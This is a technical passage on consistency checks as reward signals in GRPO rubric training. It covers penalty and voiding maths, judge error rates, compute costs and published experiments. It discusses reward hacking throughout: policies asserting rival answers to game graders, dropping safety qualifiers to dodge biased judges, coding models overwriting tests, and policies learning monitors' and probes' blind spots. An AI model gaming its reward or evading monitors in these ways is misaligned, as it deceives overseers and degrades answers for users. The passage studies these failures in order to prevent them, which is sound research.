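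The difference t − f is known as Youden's J. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses GRPO when a checker's noisy yes-or-no verdict is the entire reward. The learning signal is then proportional to J, so the policy improves if J is positive, drifts if it is zero, and gets worse if it is negative. For a consistency check, J must be large enough that λJ exceeds g, because the rubric pushes the policy in the opposite direction.

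A discount follows a similar rule, except that its deterrent grows with the reward. If the grader multiplies a flagged answer's reward by m, contradiction stops paying when

$$\frac{r+g}{r} < \frac{1-f(1-m)}{1-t(1-m)}$$

Halving the reward for a flagged answer deters a policy from contradicting itself when the gain is at most 40% of r with self-review, or 29% with the direct prompt. Setting the reward to zero raises that limit to about 150% with either check. But it also removes an average of 14.4% of the reward for consistent answers with self-review, and 39.9% with the direct prompt. A policy whose answers earn almost no reward has little to lose under any multiplier.

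### When voiding is enough

Voiding needs no penalty size. Suppose an item is worth w and the policy can assert both of two options, one of which is right. It then keeps the credit only when the judge misses the contradiction, so it earns w(1 − t) on average. If it commits to one option and is right with probability p, it earns wp(1 − f), because a false alarm can void an honest answer too. Asserting both pays better when

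$$1-t > p\,(1-f)$$

With self-review, this holds when p is below 0.33/0.856, or 0.39. With the direct prompt, the threshold is 0.237/0.601, also 0.39. The direct prompt catches more contradictions, but its extra false alarms cancel the benefit.

This calculation assumes that every false alarm voids the item, that asserting both options loses no credit elsewhere in the rubric, and that one of the two options is always right. The last assumption makes the result less worrying than it looks, because a policy that chose between the two at random would be right half the time, well above 0.39. A policy would fall below 0.39 only if it systematically preferred the wrong option, for example because of a common misconception.

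When there are more than two candidates, the two most likely may both be wrong. If q is the chance that the answer includes the right one, p/q replaces p in the condition. Asserting two options can at most double the chance of including the right one, so for a policy that otherwise commits to its best guess, p/q is at least 0.5 and asserting two does not increase the expected reward. Asserting three equally likely options lowers the ratio to 0.33 and does increase it. But three rival claims make three conflicting pairs, so the judge would probably flag such answers more often.

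The next table repeats both calculations for the detectors described earlier, again on the assumption that their error rates on the CONTRADOC documents apply to the policy's answers.

| Detector | Penalty must exceed | Average loss for consistent answers at that penalty | With voiding, asserting both pays if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct prompt | 2.7g | 1.10g | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o, majority voting | 2.0g | 0.61g | 0.30 |
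| GPT-4o, self-review | 1.9g | 0.27g | 0.39 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 1.8g | 0.23g | 0.36 |
| Perplexity Decider | 2.0g | 0.10g | 0.47 |
| Clef | 3.8g | 0.04g | 0.74 |

The best judge depends on the rule. A penalty works best with a judge that raises few false alarms, because the loss for consistent answers depends only on the ratio of t to f. Clef catches only 27% of contradictions, but a large penalty makes up for that while taking little credit from honest answers. Voiding works best with a judge that misses few contradictions, because a missed contradiction keeps its full credit and a caught one incurs no penalty to offset that. With Clef and voiding, asserting two equally likely diagnoses would raise the expected reward.

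Under voiding, the policy earns more by contradicting itself than by admitting uncertainty, and no realistic detector removes this weakness. An answer that says "It could be either, and the scan will tell" earns nothing for the diagnosis item, while an answer that asserts both diagnoses still earns a third of the item's value on average under self-review. A developer can correct this by rewarding honest uncertainty in a separate item, or by combining voiding with a deduction. With GPT-4o's error rates, the deduction would have to exceed about 0.65 of the item's value.

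### SimpleQA's rule for conflicting answers

Graders of short factual answers have long had to deal with models that give several candidate answers. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduces SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions with one accepted answer each. A language model grades each reply against the reference answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

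One question asks which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. The answer is Wout Weghorst. The reply "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" is graded incorrect even though it includes the right name, and so is a reply that names Weghorst but adds that van Dijk may have scored too. "I don't know" is graded as not attempted. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies and disagreed with the grader on only two.

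This is close to setting the reward to zero. It works well because the grader has a single reference and only has to check whether anything in the reply contradicts it, instead of searching the reply for two claims that conflict. A rubric for a long medical answer has no such reference for most of the answer's claims.

Wei and colleagues also suggest a scoring rule that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for not attempting, and negative points for an incorrect one. If a wrong answer loses 9 points, a model gains by answering only when it is more than 90% sure. Scoring "I don't know" between right and wrong answers makes it better than a caught contradiction, which voiding does not do.

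Later graders mostly keep the rule. *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (2025) lists multiple conflicting answers as a reason to mark a reply incorrect, and the SimpleQA prompt in *Cortex* (2026) does the same for contradictory answers. But *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) changed how the grader treats hedging. A reply may now mention several candidates if it eventually commits to one, and the grader marks that choice. If the reply never commits, it counts as not attempted, so a list of guesses gains nothing. The grader still marks a reply incorrect if it plainly asserts a wrong name alongside the right ones.

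Rubrics can make that distinction too. For the stroke's cause, the grader could give 5 points for committing to the right diagnosis, give none for openly leaving the matter undecided, and deduct points for asserting both diagnoses.

### Random false alarms and patterned ones

The effect of a false alarm under GRPO depends on the rest of the group. Suppose all eight rollouts are consistent and equally good. Without the check, their rewards are identical and the policy learns nothing from them. If the judge wrongly flags one, that rollout gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38 each.

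Those numbers are the same whether the penalty is 0.01 or 1, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. At least one false alarm would occur in 71% of such groups with self-review's false positive rate, and in 34% with the Perplexity model's. Rewards in a real group usually differ for other reasons too, and then the size of the penalty matters. Some variants of GRPO leave out the division, so a small penalty has a small effect.

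Random false alarms mostly add noise, which slows learning but doesn't change its direction. The judge might flag a short answer in one group and a long one in the next, so no feature of the answers predicts the penalty, and the unwanted updates tend to cancel out.

*Checking the Checkers* collects several measurements of how much reward noise a policy can tolerate. One Qwen model reached 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. A Llama model collapsed at 30%. In another experiment, flipping the reward of 10% of individual answers lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while flipping 15% of whole groups did less harm. This last comparison is the most relevant because false alarms from a consistency check affect individual answers. But the check usually changes only part of the reward, so its mistakes should do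 less damage than a full flip.

False alarms that follow a pattern are worse because the policy can learn to avoid them. If the judge flags qualified answers at a rate f_q and unqualified ones at a lower rate f_u, dropping the qualifier raises the average reward whenever

$$v < \lambda\,(f_q - f_u)$$

where v is the reward that the qualifier earns from the rubric. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 30% of answers that give separate doses for adults and children, but only 5% of answers that give a single dose. With a penalty of 0.4, leaving out the children's dose gains 0.10. That is as much as one item in a rubric of ten equal items, so unless the rubric gives at least that much for mentioning children, training will favour the less careful answer.

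Averaging over many groups does not cancel the pressure, because it has the same direction every time. Dropping flagged rollouts weakens the pressure but does not remove it. The policy then gets no penalty for the qualifier, but good unqualified answers stay in the batch more often and so get more reinforcement.

The closest evidence comes from arithmetic. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, Qwen and OLMo, with graders designed to make mistakes. One grader rejected correct answers that used a common piece of math formatting, and the models stopped using it. Another rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo kept to English but added repetitive words that made the language detector misidentify the language. Training took longer with both graders, but accuracy on the arithmetic eventually recovered.

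It recovered because neither formatting nor language affects whether a sum is right. In medical advice, the qualifier is part of what makes the answer right, so a policy that drops it becomes less accurate. The reward would not show this unless the rubric had items for those qualifiers. Egashira and colleagues did not test rubric rewards. A judge's bias against qualifiers would be less absolute than a rule against English, so the change would probably be slower.

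A larger penalty λ makes this problem worse. The developer should first compare the judge's false positive rates on qualified answers (f_q) and unqualified answers (f_u). If the rates differ greatly, the developer should correct the judge's instructions or give each important qualifier an item worth more than λ(f_q − f_u).

### Penalties and screening in experiments

Dropping a flagged rollout is called screening, and researchers have compared it directly with penalties. Earlier experiments on the same coding task trained Qwen3-4B for 200 steps, with three runs per setting. The penalty equalled the reward for a correct solution. Without intervention, the trained model cheated on about 79% of test problems.

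With a perfect monitor, both methods worked. Cheating stayed near zero with the penalty and reached 0.9% with screening, and in both cases the model solved more problems than one trained without the loophole. The 0.9% is surprising, because no cheating answer contributed to an update. But correct answers that also tried to overwrite the tests did contribute, and they probably sustained the habit. Similarly, screening out contradictory answers might still leave the policy naming rival diagnoses in vaguer terms.

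When monitors were imperfect, penalties suppressed cheating better than screening did, but screening harmed learning less. Cheating rose above 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run. At equal monitor accuracy, models trained with screening solved 2.3 percentage points more problems than those trained with penalties. Penalizing a wrongly flagged answer discourages everything else in it, while screening only removes the answer from training.

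Both effects appeared when the monitor was a language model. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught about 85% to 95% of the cheating answers, but its overall accuracy during training was only about 50% because it also flagged many honest ones. The penalty still kept cheating down, while two of the three screening runs failed. Both methods damaged learning. Screening can fail abruptly when the monitor flags too many answers. Once it removes more than half the batch, a few missed cheating answers make up a large part of what remains and can dominate the update. A consistency judge with a 40% false positive rate would come close to removing half the batch even if no answer contradicted itself.

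The one penalty run that failed used a monitor with 90% accuracy. Cheating earned 0.8 on average and a wrong but honest solution earned 0.5, so cheating was the better option on problems the model could not solve. Raising the penalty from 3 to 4 would have cut the average for cheating to −0.1. However, the condition for deterrence does not reliably predict which runs fail. With a 70% accurate monitor and the same penalty of 3, cheating earned 1.4 on average, compared with 0.65 for honest attempts at a 35% success rate, yet none of the three penalty runs failed. A policy cannot exploit a trick it has not discovered, and three runs are too few to show how often a policy would discover it.

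Wong and colleagues later ran each setting ten times, training for 400 steps on the coding task, and got less encouraging results. When they applied a penalty based on a realistic monitor (either a language model or a small classifier run on the policy's internal activity), most runs still ended in cheating. Simulated monitors that made random mistakes did as well or better, even at 70% or 90% accuracy and even when the realistic monitor had been more accurate before training. Unlike random mistakes, a real monitor's mistakes have a pattern that the policy can learn.

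They also found a trade-off in the strength of the intervention. A monitor has to intervene enough to remove the advantage of cheating, but frequent or heavy penalties can make the monitor the main source of reward, which encourages the policy to find the monitor's blind spots. The smallest penalty that meets the deterrence condition, with some margin for error, is therefore a better choice than the largest one that training can tolerate.

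Setting that penalty requires up-to-date error rates, which the training logs cannot supply. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that a record of prompts, answers and verdicts looks the same whether or not the checker is accepting bad answers. For a consistency check, a falling number of flags could mean that the policy contradicts itself less or that the judge misses more contradictions. Only independent labels on a sample of answers can distinguish the two. If those labels showed that self-review's detection rate had fallen from 67% to 40%, with false alarms unchanged, the penalty would need to rise from 1.9g to 3.9g.

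## The cost of running the check in training

A training run grades hundreds of answers at every step, so even a few seconds per answer can delay the whole run. The cost depends mainly on the design of the check. Reading each answer in a single call adds at most a few dollars per step, while comparing every pair of claims can take hundreds of times as many calls. Published running times for claim checking are long mostly because the systems handle outside evidence and make requests one at a time. A consistency check can avoid both.

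### Calls and tokens per step

Suppose each training step uses 64 prompts with eight rollouts each, or 512 answers, and each answer contains 30 claims. A judge that reads whole answers needs 512 calls per step. A pairwise check needs 435 comparisons per answer, or 222,720 per step, and twice that if the classifier reads each pair in both orders. It also needs at least 512 calls to extract the claims.

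The cost of the calls depends on how long the answers and claims are. The answers collected for *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) contain about one claim for every 18 tokens, and a claim written out separately takes about 17. An answer with 30 claims is therefore about 550 tokens long. The table uses prices from *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which lists GPT-4o-mini at $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at $3 and $15. Neither model is among the detectors tested earlier, so the prices only indicate the scale of the cost.

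| Work per step | Calls | Input tokens | Output tokens | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check each whole answer | 512 | 0.61 million | 0.08 million | $0.14 | $3.00 |
| Extract the claims | 512 | 0.61 million | 0.26 million | $0.25 | $5.76 |
| Compare every pair of claims | 222,720 | 29.8 million | 0.22 million | $4.61 | $92.87 |
| Compare pairs on the same subject | 30,720 | 4.1 million | 0.03 million | $0.64 | $12.81 |

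These figures assume that the question and instructions add 650 tokens to each answer, and that a verdict with quotes takes 150. Each pair needs a 134-token prompt and a one-token verdict. The last row assumes six subjects with five claims each, as in the earlier example.

Extracting the claims costs nearly twice as much as checking the whole answer, even before the judge compares them, because output tokens are expensive and the list of claims is almost as long as the answer. Recording each claim's qualifiers in separate fields would make the list even longer. Reasoning is also expensive because it adds output tokens. If Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each whole-answer verdict, the cost per step rises from $3.00 to $10.68. Self-review needs a second call for every answer, and majority voting needs several calls.

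Over 600 steps, the plain whole-answer check costs about $83 with the cheaper model and $1,800 with the stronger one. Comparing every pair costs about $2,800 and $56,000 respectively, not counting extraction. A small classifier on the developer's own hardware avoids these fees but still has to process every pair. At 5,000 pairs a second, processing each pair in both orders would take 89 seconds per step.

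Grading against the rubric may already take far more calls than the check would add. *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025), which also trains on 64 prompts with eight rollouts each, reports 5,888 grader calls per step, or 11.5 per answer. One more call per answer would add 9%. Sending every pair of claims to the same grader would take 38 times as many calls as the rubric. If the grader marks the whole rubric in one call, however, a separate consistency call would double the number of calls.

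### What claim checking has cost in practice

The resampling method of Mündler and colleagues is an expensive way to look for contradictions. The original texts averaged 259 tokens, and detection used 79 times as many, or about 20,000 tokens per text. That cost about $0.04 per text at 2023 prices. The full procedure for removing contradictions used 90 times as many tokens as the original text and cost about $0.05.

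Much of this work is unnecessary for a check on finished answers. The judge already has both statements, so no model has to write a second sentence. The resampling method also repeats all the text before the sentence in each request, so total prompt length grows with the square of the text's length. Under the assumptions above, a single call that checks the whole answer uses about 2.5 times as many tokens as the answer. That multiple falls as answers get longer because the instructions stay the same length.

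Fact-checking pipelines are slow because they make many requests for each answer. VeriScore, for example, extracts the claims from an answer and checks each one against web search results. Rajendhran and colleagues describe a typical answer with 14 sentences and 23 claims, which needs 14 calls to extract the claims, 23 searches and 23 calls to verify them. This adds up to about 60 requests and 100 seconds. Checking 512 such answers one after another would take more than 14 hours.

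VeriFastScore replaces VeriScore's extraction and verification calls with a single call to an 8-billion-parameter model. The system searches the web for each sentence of the answer and gives the model all the results at once, and the model lists the claims with a verdict on each. Its developers trained the model on about 9,000 answers that VeriScore had already labelled, which took one to two days on four A100 processors. They report that the system is 6.6 times as fast as VeriScore overall and 9.9 times as fast without the searches. The average times in the paper imply that it is only about 4.5 and 8.7 times as fast, perhaps because the developers averaged the speed-ups of individual answers.

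The faster model's scores correlated at 0.80 with VeriScore's on individual answers. GPT-4o, given the same task with three examples, reached only 0.33 and found no claims in about 29% of cases. A single call can therefore replace a long pipeline, but for this task the model needed special training. Rajendhran and colleagues still consider their model less suited to reinforcement learning because it has to write out the full list of claims. They tried a version that produces only a score, but it was less accurate and less reliable.

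*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) made VeriScore fast enough for training without changing its basic method. This version extracts claims from all the sentences of an answer at once, runs the searches without waiting for each to finish, and verifies all the claims at once. The average time per answer fell from two minutes to less than five seconds. To reach that speed, claim checking ran on 32 H100 processors, while the rest of the training setup used 40.

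Running requests in parallel saves time but not computation. In tests by Li and colleagues, whose KLCF training method compares answers with lists of verified facts, parallel requests cut VeriScore's time per answer from 235 seconds to 11. The number of input tokens stayed at about 335,000, most of it presumably evidence for the model to read. A consistency check needs no evidence, so it should use far less computation, whether or not its requests run in parallel.

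### Rewards that avoid searching during training

KLCF does its searching before training begins. It samples eight answers per prompt from the untrained model, extracts their claims and verifies them against a copy of Wikipedia. The verified claims become a checklist of about ten facts per prompt. The researchers also use the supported and refuted claims to train a model that estimates whether a new claim is true without looking anything up.

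During training, one model compares each answer with its checklist, while another extracts the claims for the truth estimator to score. KLCF avoids searching but still has to extract claims. Each training batch again had 64 prompts, with eight rollouts per prompt.

| Time per training step | KLCF | FActScore as the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the answers | 35 s | 35 s |
| Computing the reward | 127 s | 1,056 s |
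| Other work, including the update | 50 s | 50 s |
| Total | 212 s | 1,141 s |

The reward calculation is 8.3 times as fast and the whole training step 5.4 times as fast. Preparation takes about 20 hours on four processors. Each step saves 929 seconds, so the time saved matches the preparation time after 78 steps. Training uses 16 processors, so in processor time the two match after about 20 steps.

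A consistency check cannot save as much this way, because it has no searches to move. But a developer can still do some of the work once per prompt rather than once per rollout, as with the list of mutually exclusive rubric items described earlier. KLCF's saving also narrows what the reward can cover, because the checklist contains only facts that the untrained model produced.

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) also avoids most of the written judging. Its method, RLFR, uses probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). One set of probes finds claims that are probably false. The model being trained then has to keep, retract or correct each claim, and a second set scores how well it does. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, provided the verdicts used to train the probes.

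Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818. The researchers estimate that using Gemini directly would have cost $344,064, or about 90 times as much. The lower figure covers only the rewards, not the Gemini labels needed to train the probes. The reward still includes a language model's judgement of whether each response is readable and on topic.

That 90-fold saving would be much smaller for a consistency check. RLFR's rewards cost about $13 per step, more than the $3.00 whole-answer check in the table. The comparison is rough because the two runs differ in size and in what they grade, but it suggests that the saving comes largely from the high price of Gemini with web search. It is also unclear whether probes like these, which are meant to detect false claims, could detect that two claims are incompatible.

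A policy trained against a probe may also learn to produce activations that the probe misclassifies. Prasad and colleagues therefore run the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, so the policy can influence the score only through the text it writes. They found no sign of evasion in a 360-step run but say longer training might change this. In the coding experiments described earlier, small classifiers that read the policy's own activations did not prevent cheating in most runs. When a probe's output is uncertain, Prasad and colleagues suggest calling a verifier that needs more compute, which would suit a consistency check too.

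### How a slow reward holds up training

GRPO cannot calculate an answer's advantage until it has rewards for the whole group. In the simplest arrangement, called synchronous training, the system writes all the answers, scores them all and then updates the policy. The time per step is

$$T = T_{\text{write}} + T_{\text{score}} + T_{\text{update}}$$

*Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* reports about 40 seconds for writing, 60 for scoring and 15 for the update, 115 in total. While the judge scores, any processors reserved for the policy sit idle. If scoring time grows in proportion to the number of calls, one whole-answer check per rollout would add about 5 seconds.

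Answers finish at different times, so the system can start scoring the short ones while the policy is still writing the long ones. This is asynchronous scoring. At best, it reduces the time per step to

$$T = \max(T_{\text{write}},\, T_{\text{score}}) + T_{\text{update}}$$

which is 75 seconds in this example. The policy still learns from the same answers and rewards, so nothing is lost except some simplicity. But the method can hide only as much scoring time as there is writing time. KLCF's 212-second step would fall to 177 at best, because scoring takes much longer than writing.

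*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared rewards calculated by simple rules with rewards from a language model. The time per training step rose from 313 seconds with the rules to 449 seconds with the model, an increase of 43.5%, even though the model ran on separate hardware and scored answers asynchronously.

Separate hardware can also be wasteful. According to *RollPacker* (2025), training systems often reserve a fixed share of their processors, such as a quarter, for the judge. It measured a 7-billion-parameter judge using only about 22.6% of its processor's capacity on average, because the judge usually had few answers to score at once. *RollPacker* instead runs the judge on the same processors as the policy. *StageBreaker* (2026), which trains video models, found that asynchronous scoring on separate processors was 22%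 slower than sharing processors, because the judge's processors were idle during the policy update.

*RL in the Wild* (2025) defines asynchronous training as a bigger change than asynchronous scoring, in which the policy keeps writing new answers while the system updates it. This change keeps more processors busy, but some of the answers come from an older version of the policy. ROLL Flash, the system in *Part II* (2025), limits how many versions old an answer can be. *History Rhymes* (2025) warns that too large a gap fills training with outdated signals, and that discarding answers beyond the limit wastes the computation used to write them. A consistency check that adds a few seconds does not justify asynchronous training by itself. Asynchronous scoring is the safer step to try first.

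### What each saving gives up

The simplest way to save money is to put the check in the judge call that already marks the rubric, so that the judge reads the question and answer only once. If the check adds 300 tokens of instructions and 150 of output, its cost with Claude Sonnet 4.6 falls from $3.00 per step to $1.61. But the judge may become more lenient, as judges did in Liao and colleagues' tests when they had to apply many rules at once. The saving is too small to justify missing many more contradictions.

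Comparing only claims about the same subject cuts the cost of the pairwise comparisons in the table by 86% and also reduces false alarms. The extractor can label each claim's subject as it writes the list, so labeling needs no extra call, but a wrong label can make the check miss a contradiction.

The grader can also check only the answers with the highest rubric scores, since a contradiction in a low-scoring answer probably added little to its reward. Checking the top four of each group of eight halves the number of calls. But penalties can change the ranking. Suppose four answers score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the judge flags the first two. If the grader halves their rewards, they fall to 0.45 and 0.40, and the unchecked answer with 0.6 now has the highest advantage. The grader should continue down the list until it has checked every answer that ends up above the group's average.

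If only good answers are checked, only good answers can lose reward to false alarms. With GPT-4o's self-review and a penalty of 0.32, as in the earlier example, a consistent answer in the top half loses an average of 0.046, which narrows the gap in reward between good and bad answers. The check also has to wait for the rubric marks, so it can't run at the same time as the marking.

A small trained detector reduces the compute needed for each call. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives an example of a run with 100,000 steps, 512 prompts per step and eight rollouts per prompt, which needs about 400 million reward calls. Replacing a 7-billion-parameter reward model with one of 350 million parameters might double the speed and save days of processor time. The 600-step run above needs only about 307,000 whole-answer calls, so a developer would save far less processor time, perhaps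 less than it takes to train the detector.

A cheap judge may also become less reliable as training goes on. Yang and colleagues trained a policy with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade a separate set of medical answers every 20 steps. Both judges' scores rose at first. After about step 240, Claude's scores fell while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising, and the gap grew from 29 percentage points to 44. The judges were scoring answers against a rubric rather than checking for contradictions, but a policy could exploit a weak consistency detector in the same way.

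Checking a random sample of rollouts lowers the cost without changing the judge. It also makes each contradiction less likely to lose credit. If the grader checks a share s of the answers, the penalty has to satisfy

$$\lambda > \frac{g}{s\,(t-f)}$$

where g, t and f are the gain from contradiction, the true positive rate and the false positive rate, as before. With self-review and a quarter of the answers checked, the minimum penalty rises from 1.9g to 7.6g. The average loss for consistent answers stays at 0.27g, but it now comes in rarer and larger deductions, which makes training noisier.

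GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which limits how far a larger penalty can lower an answer's advantage and so weakens this correction. Weng et al. and Chen et al. both leave out this division.

Checking only a sample of answers works badly with voiding, because voiding has no penalty that can be raised to make up for the contradictions missed. When the grader checks a quarter of the answers, self-review catches only about 17% of contradictions. Asserting both options then earns more reward on average than asserting one whenever the policy's chance of picking the right one is below 0.86, compared with 0.39 when the grader checks every answer.

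Checking a random sample of answers with Claude Sonnet 4.6 is more useful for monitoring a cheap detector than for replacing it. Checking 26 of the 512 answers costs about $0.15 per step. If Sonnet and the detector start to disagree more often, people can label some of the disputed answers before the policy trains for hundreds more steps against a failing detector.

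## What happened when consistency was rewarded

No published training run seems to have checked the claims within one answer for contradictions while using a rubric for the main reward. The closest experiments rewarded a related kind of consistency, usually between a model's written reasoning and its final answer. In the two clearest cases, the share of inconsistent outputs fell by two-thirds and by nearly three-quarters. Where researchers also measured accuracy, it usually changed little. These results probably overstate how well the check would work in rubric training, because a rubric can reward a model for being inconsistent, and the main reward in these runs did not.

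### Early rewards for agreeing with a text

Researchers used NLI models as rewards before rubric-based training became common. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Paul Roit and colleagues (2023) rewarded a model when the source document entailed its summary. The summaries became more faithful and more concise, according to both automatic measures and human raters. Conciseness is welcome in a summary, but this kind of reward also encourages a model to leave out details because each one risks being unsupported by the document, and a model could score perfectly by stating one safe fact.

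Chatbot researchers faced a similar problem. In *Generating Persona Consistent Dialogues by Exploiting Natural Language Inference*, Haoyu Song and colleagues (2020) rewarded replies that agreed with a written description of the speaker. They also scored how natural a reply sounded, so agreement alone was not enough.

Marwa Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to play a patient, a student and a chat partner. One measure compares a speaker's lines with that speaker's earlier lines, which is close to comparing claims within an answer. They report that training reduced inconsistency by more than 55%. But a model playing a patient has no rubric to satisfy and gains nothing by giving two incompatible histories.

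### Matching the reasoning to the answer

Rewarding a model only for its final answer can make its reasoning less consistent. In *CLARITY*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on multiple-choice exam questions in law and medicine. In a pilot run on the law questions that rewarded only the final answer, the share of responses with logical fallacies rose from 7% to 31%. Inconsistency between the reasoning and the answer rose mainly in two forms. The model chose only some of the options its reasoning had endorsed, or it chose a different option from the one its reasoning had settled on.

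To fix this, they added a second copy of the same small model as a checker, which reads the reasoning and lists the options that the reasoning supports. The policy gets 1 point for choosing exactly the right options. It loses 1 point if the checker's list doesn't match the policy's final choice, or if the checker can't find a clear judgement. The checker doesn't need legal or medical knowledge, because it only has to recognise sentences such as "option B is invalid".

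Training had two stages. The first used 500 questions and rewarded the policy for discussing the options one at a time, so that the checker could follow its reasoning. The second replaced that reward with the consistency penalty. Lin and colleagues also made harder questions by recombining parts of easy ones. The table shows the effect of each change separately, averaged over law and medicine.

| Training | Reasoning matches answer | Answer is right | Both |
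|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5% | 39.4% | 35.5% |
| Reward for the answer only | 75.3% | 61.1% | 51.4% |
| Answer reward and recombined questions | 82.2% | 61.1% | 55.1% |
| Answer reward and two-stage consistency training | 91.6% | 59.3% | 56.0% |
| All of these | 91.8% | 61.3% | 58.9% |

The abstract reports that consistency improved by 16.5% and accuracy by 7.5%. Both figures are percentage points, and the accuracy figure comes from the last column, which counts only answers that are both right and consistent. Ordinary accuracy rose by 0.2 points, and consistency training without the recombined questions lowered it by 1.8 points. The untrained model was almost as consistent as the final one, so the penalty mostly kept the answer reward from making the model less consistent.

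Consistency also improved among wrong answers. On the law questions, the policy trained only on answers gave 878 wrong ones, and its reasoning matched 513 of them. The policy trained with the full method gave 922 wrong answers, and its reasoning matched 840. Readers could often spot the first policy's mistakes because its reasoning supported a different answer, but they could rarely do so with the full method.

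Human experts found a smaller improvement than the automatic measure showed. One expert in each field used a five-point scale to rate how sound and consistent the reasoning was on a sample of 50 questions. The average rose from 3.0 to 3.1 in law, where measured consistency had risen by 25 points, and from 3.5 to 3.8 in medicine. The samples are too small to be conclusive, but they suggest that matching the final answer is only a small part of what makes reasoning sound.

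Models that answer questions about images have the same problem. In *CORA*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained four Qwen models with 2 to 7 billion parameters on visual, mathematical and puzzle tasks. When they rewarded correct and properly formatted answers, inconsistency between the models' reasoning and answers lasted throughout training and often grew. When the two disagreed, the answer was correct more often than the reasoning, which suggests that the models were learning to answer without relying on the reasoning they wrote.

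Cao and colleagues collected about 90,000 labelled examples and used 80% of them to train a small NLI classifier. The question and the reasoning form its first text and the final answer its second. During training, the classifier's estimate that the two agree became an extra reward. The researchers normalised it separately from the reward for the task:

$$A_i = \alpha\,\frac{r^{\text{task}}_i-\mu_{\text{task}}}{\sigma_{\text{task}}} + \beta\,\frac{r^{\text{cons}}_i-\mu_{\text{cons}}}{\sigma_{\text{cons}}}$$

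μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each reward within the group of rollouts, and α and β set the balance between the two rewards. Normalizing the rewards this way prevents the one that varies more from dominating the other, but it also magnifies trivial differences. If the classifier scores eight consistent rollouts between 0.97 and 0.99, the lowest can be penalized as much as it would be if the scores ran from 0.2 to 0.9. This design is therefore unsuitable for a grader that flags contradictions unless such small differences in its scores are reliable.

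Rewarding consistency led to lower inconsistency than ordinary training in 17 of 20 combinations of model and test, and higher accuracy in 15. The three increases in inconsistency were all in the two smaller models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had the best results, improving on both measures in all five tests. On one set of visual puzzles, its inconsistency fell from 16.3% to 3.4%, though its accuracy rose only from 76.1% to 76.6%.

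The smallest model showed the opposite pattern on the same puzzles. Its accuracy rose from 51% to 63% while its inconsistency stayed at almost 100%, so better consistency can't explain the gain. Cao and colleagues suggest that small models may write reasoning with too little content for a consistency reward to improve. A developer training a small model should therefore confirm that its answers contain checkable claims before adding a consistency check.

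### A discount for replies that ignore their plan

A different design makes consistency a condition for keeping the full reward. Zheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MOCC-R1*, trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct to write a counsellor's next reply to a client. The model first describes the client's state and then chooses a plan before it writes the reply. A judge rates whether the plan fits the conversation and whether the reply carries out the plan. The lower rating becomes the consistency score c, which can be 1, 0.6, 0.3 or 0. The reward is

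$$R = Q\,(0.5 + 0.5\,c)$$

where Q is the quality of the reply. Q depends mainly on similarity to what the real counsellor said, and an unsafe reply gets zero. A reply that only weakly follows its plan keeps 65% of its quality score, and no reply loses more than half. Zheng and colleagues chose multiplication because a separate bonus could over-reward a coherent but poor reply. With this formula, a worthless reply earns nothing however consistent it is.

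Inconsistency was 12% when consistency was rewarded, compared with 43% for a policy trained on quality alone. The share of replies that carried out the plan rose from 60% to 89%, and the share of plans that fitted the conversation rose from 85% to 96%. One judge model supplied the training scores and another, GPT-5.5, measured the results, so the gains don't just reflect the policy learning the training judge's quirks.

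A clinical psychologist and two graduate students also compared the two policies on 300 conversations. They preferred the new policy for consistency in 76% of comparisons and the old one in 12%. For helpfulness, they preferred the new policy in 67% and the old one in 10%. This is the best evidence from any of these runs that a consistency reward can make responses better for human readers as well as raise a judge's scores.

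Even so, a policy can become more consistent by making plans that are easier to carry out. In the one printed example, the client has denied any social problems from drinking. The trained model plans to reflect that back and does so. The real counsellor asked whether the client had given up important activities, which could have brought out something new. The model's reply matches its plan but adds little. One example can't show that plans became easier in general, and the helpfulness ratings suggest that any such effect was small.

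### Agreement with other rollouts

An earlier reward for agreeing with the majority of rollouts led a small model to answer 0 to every question. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used agreement more cautiously in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*. They split each rollout's reasoning into steps and had the policy itself judge whether each of the other rollouts supported or contradicted each step. Rollouts with a correct final answer counted four times as much as the rest.

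The resulting score only adjusts how strongly training reinforces or discourages each step, by at most 20% in either direction. The final answer still determines whether a rollout is reinforced or discouraged overall, so the policy can't earn a reward through consistency alone. Removing the limits on the adjustment made training unstable and lowered accuracy on one set of mathematics problems from 85.4% to 76.0%.

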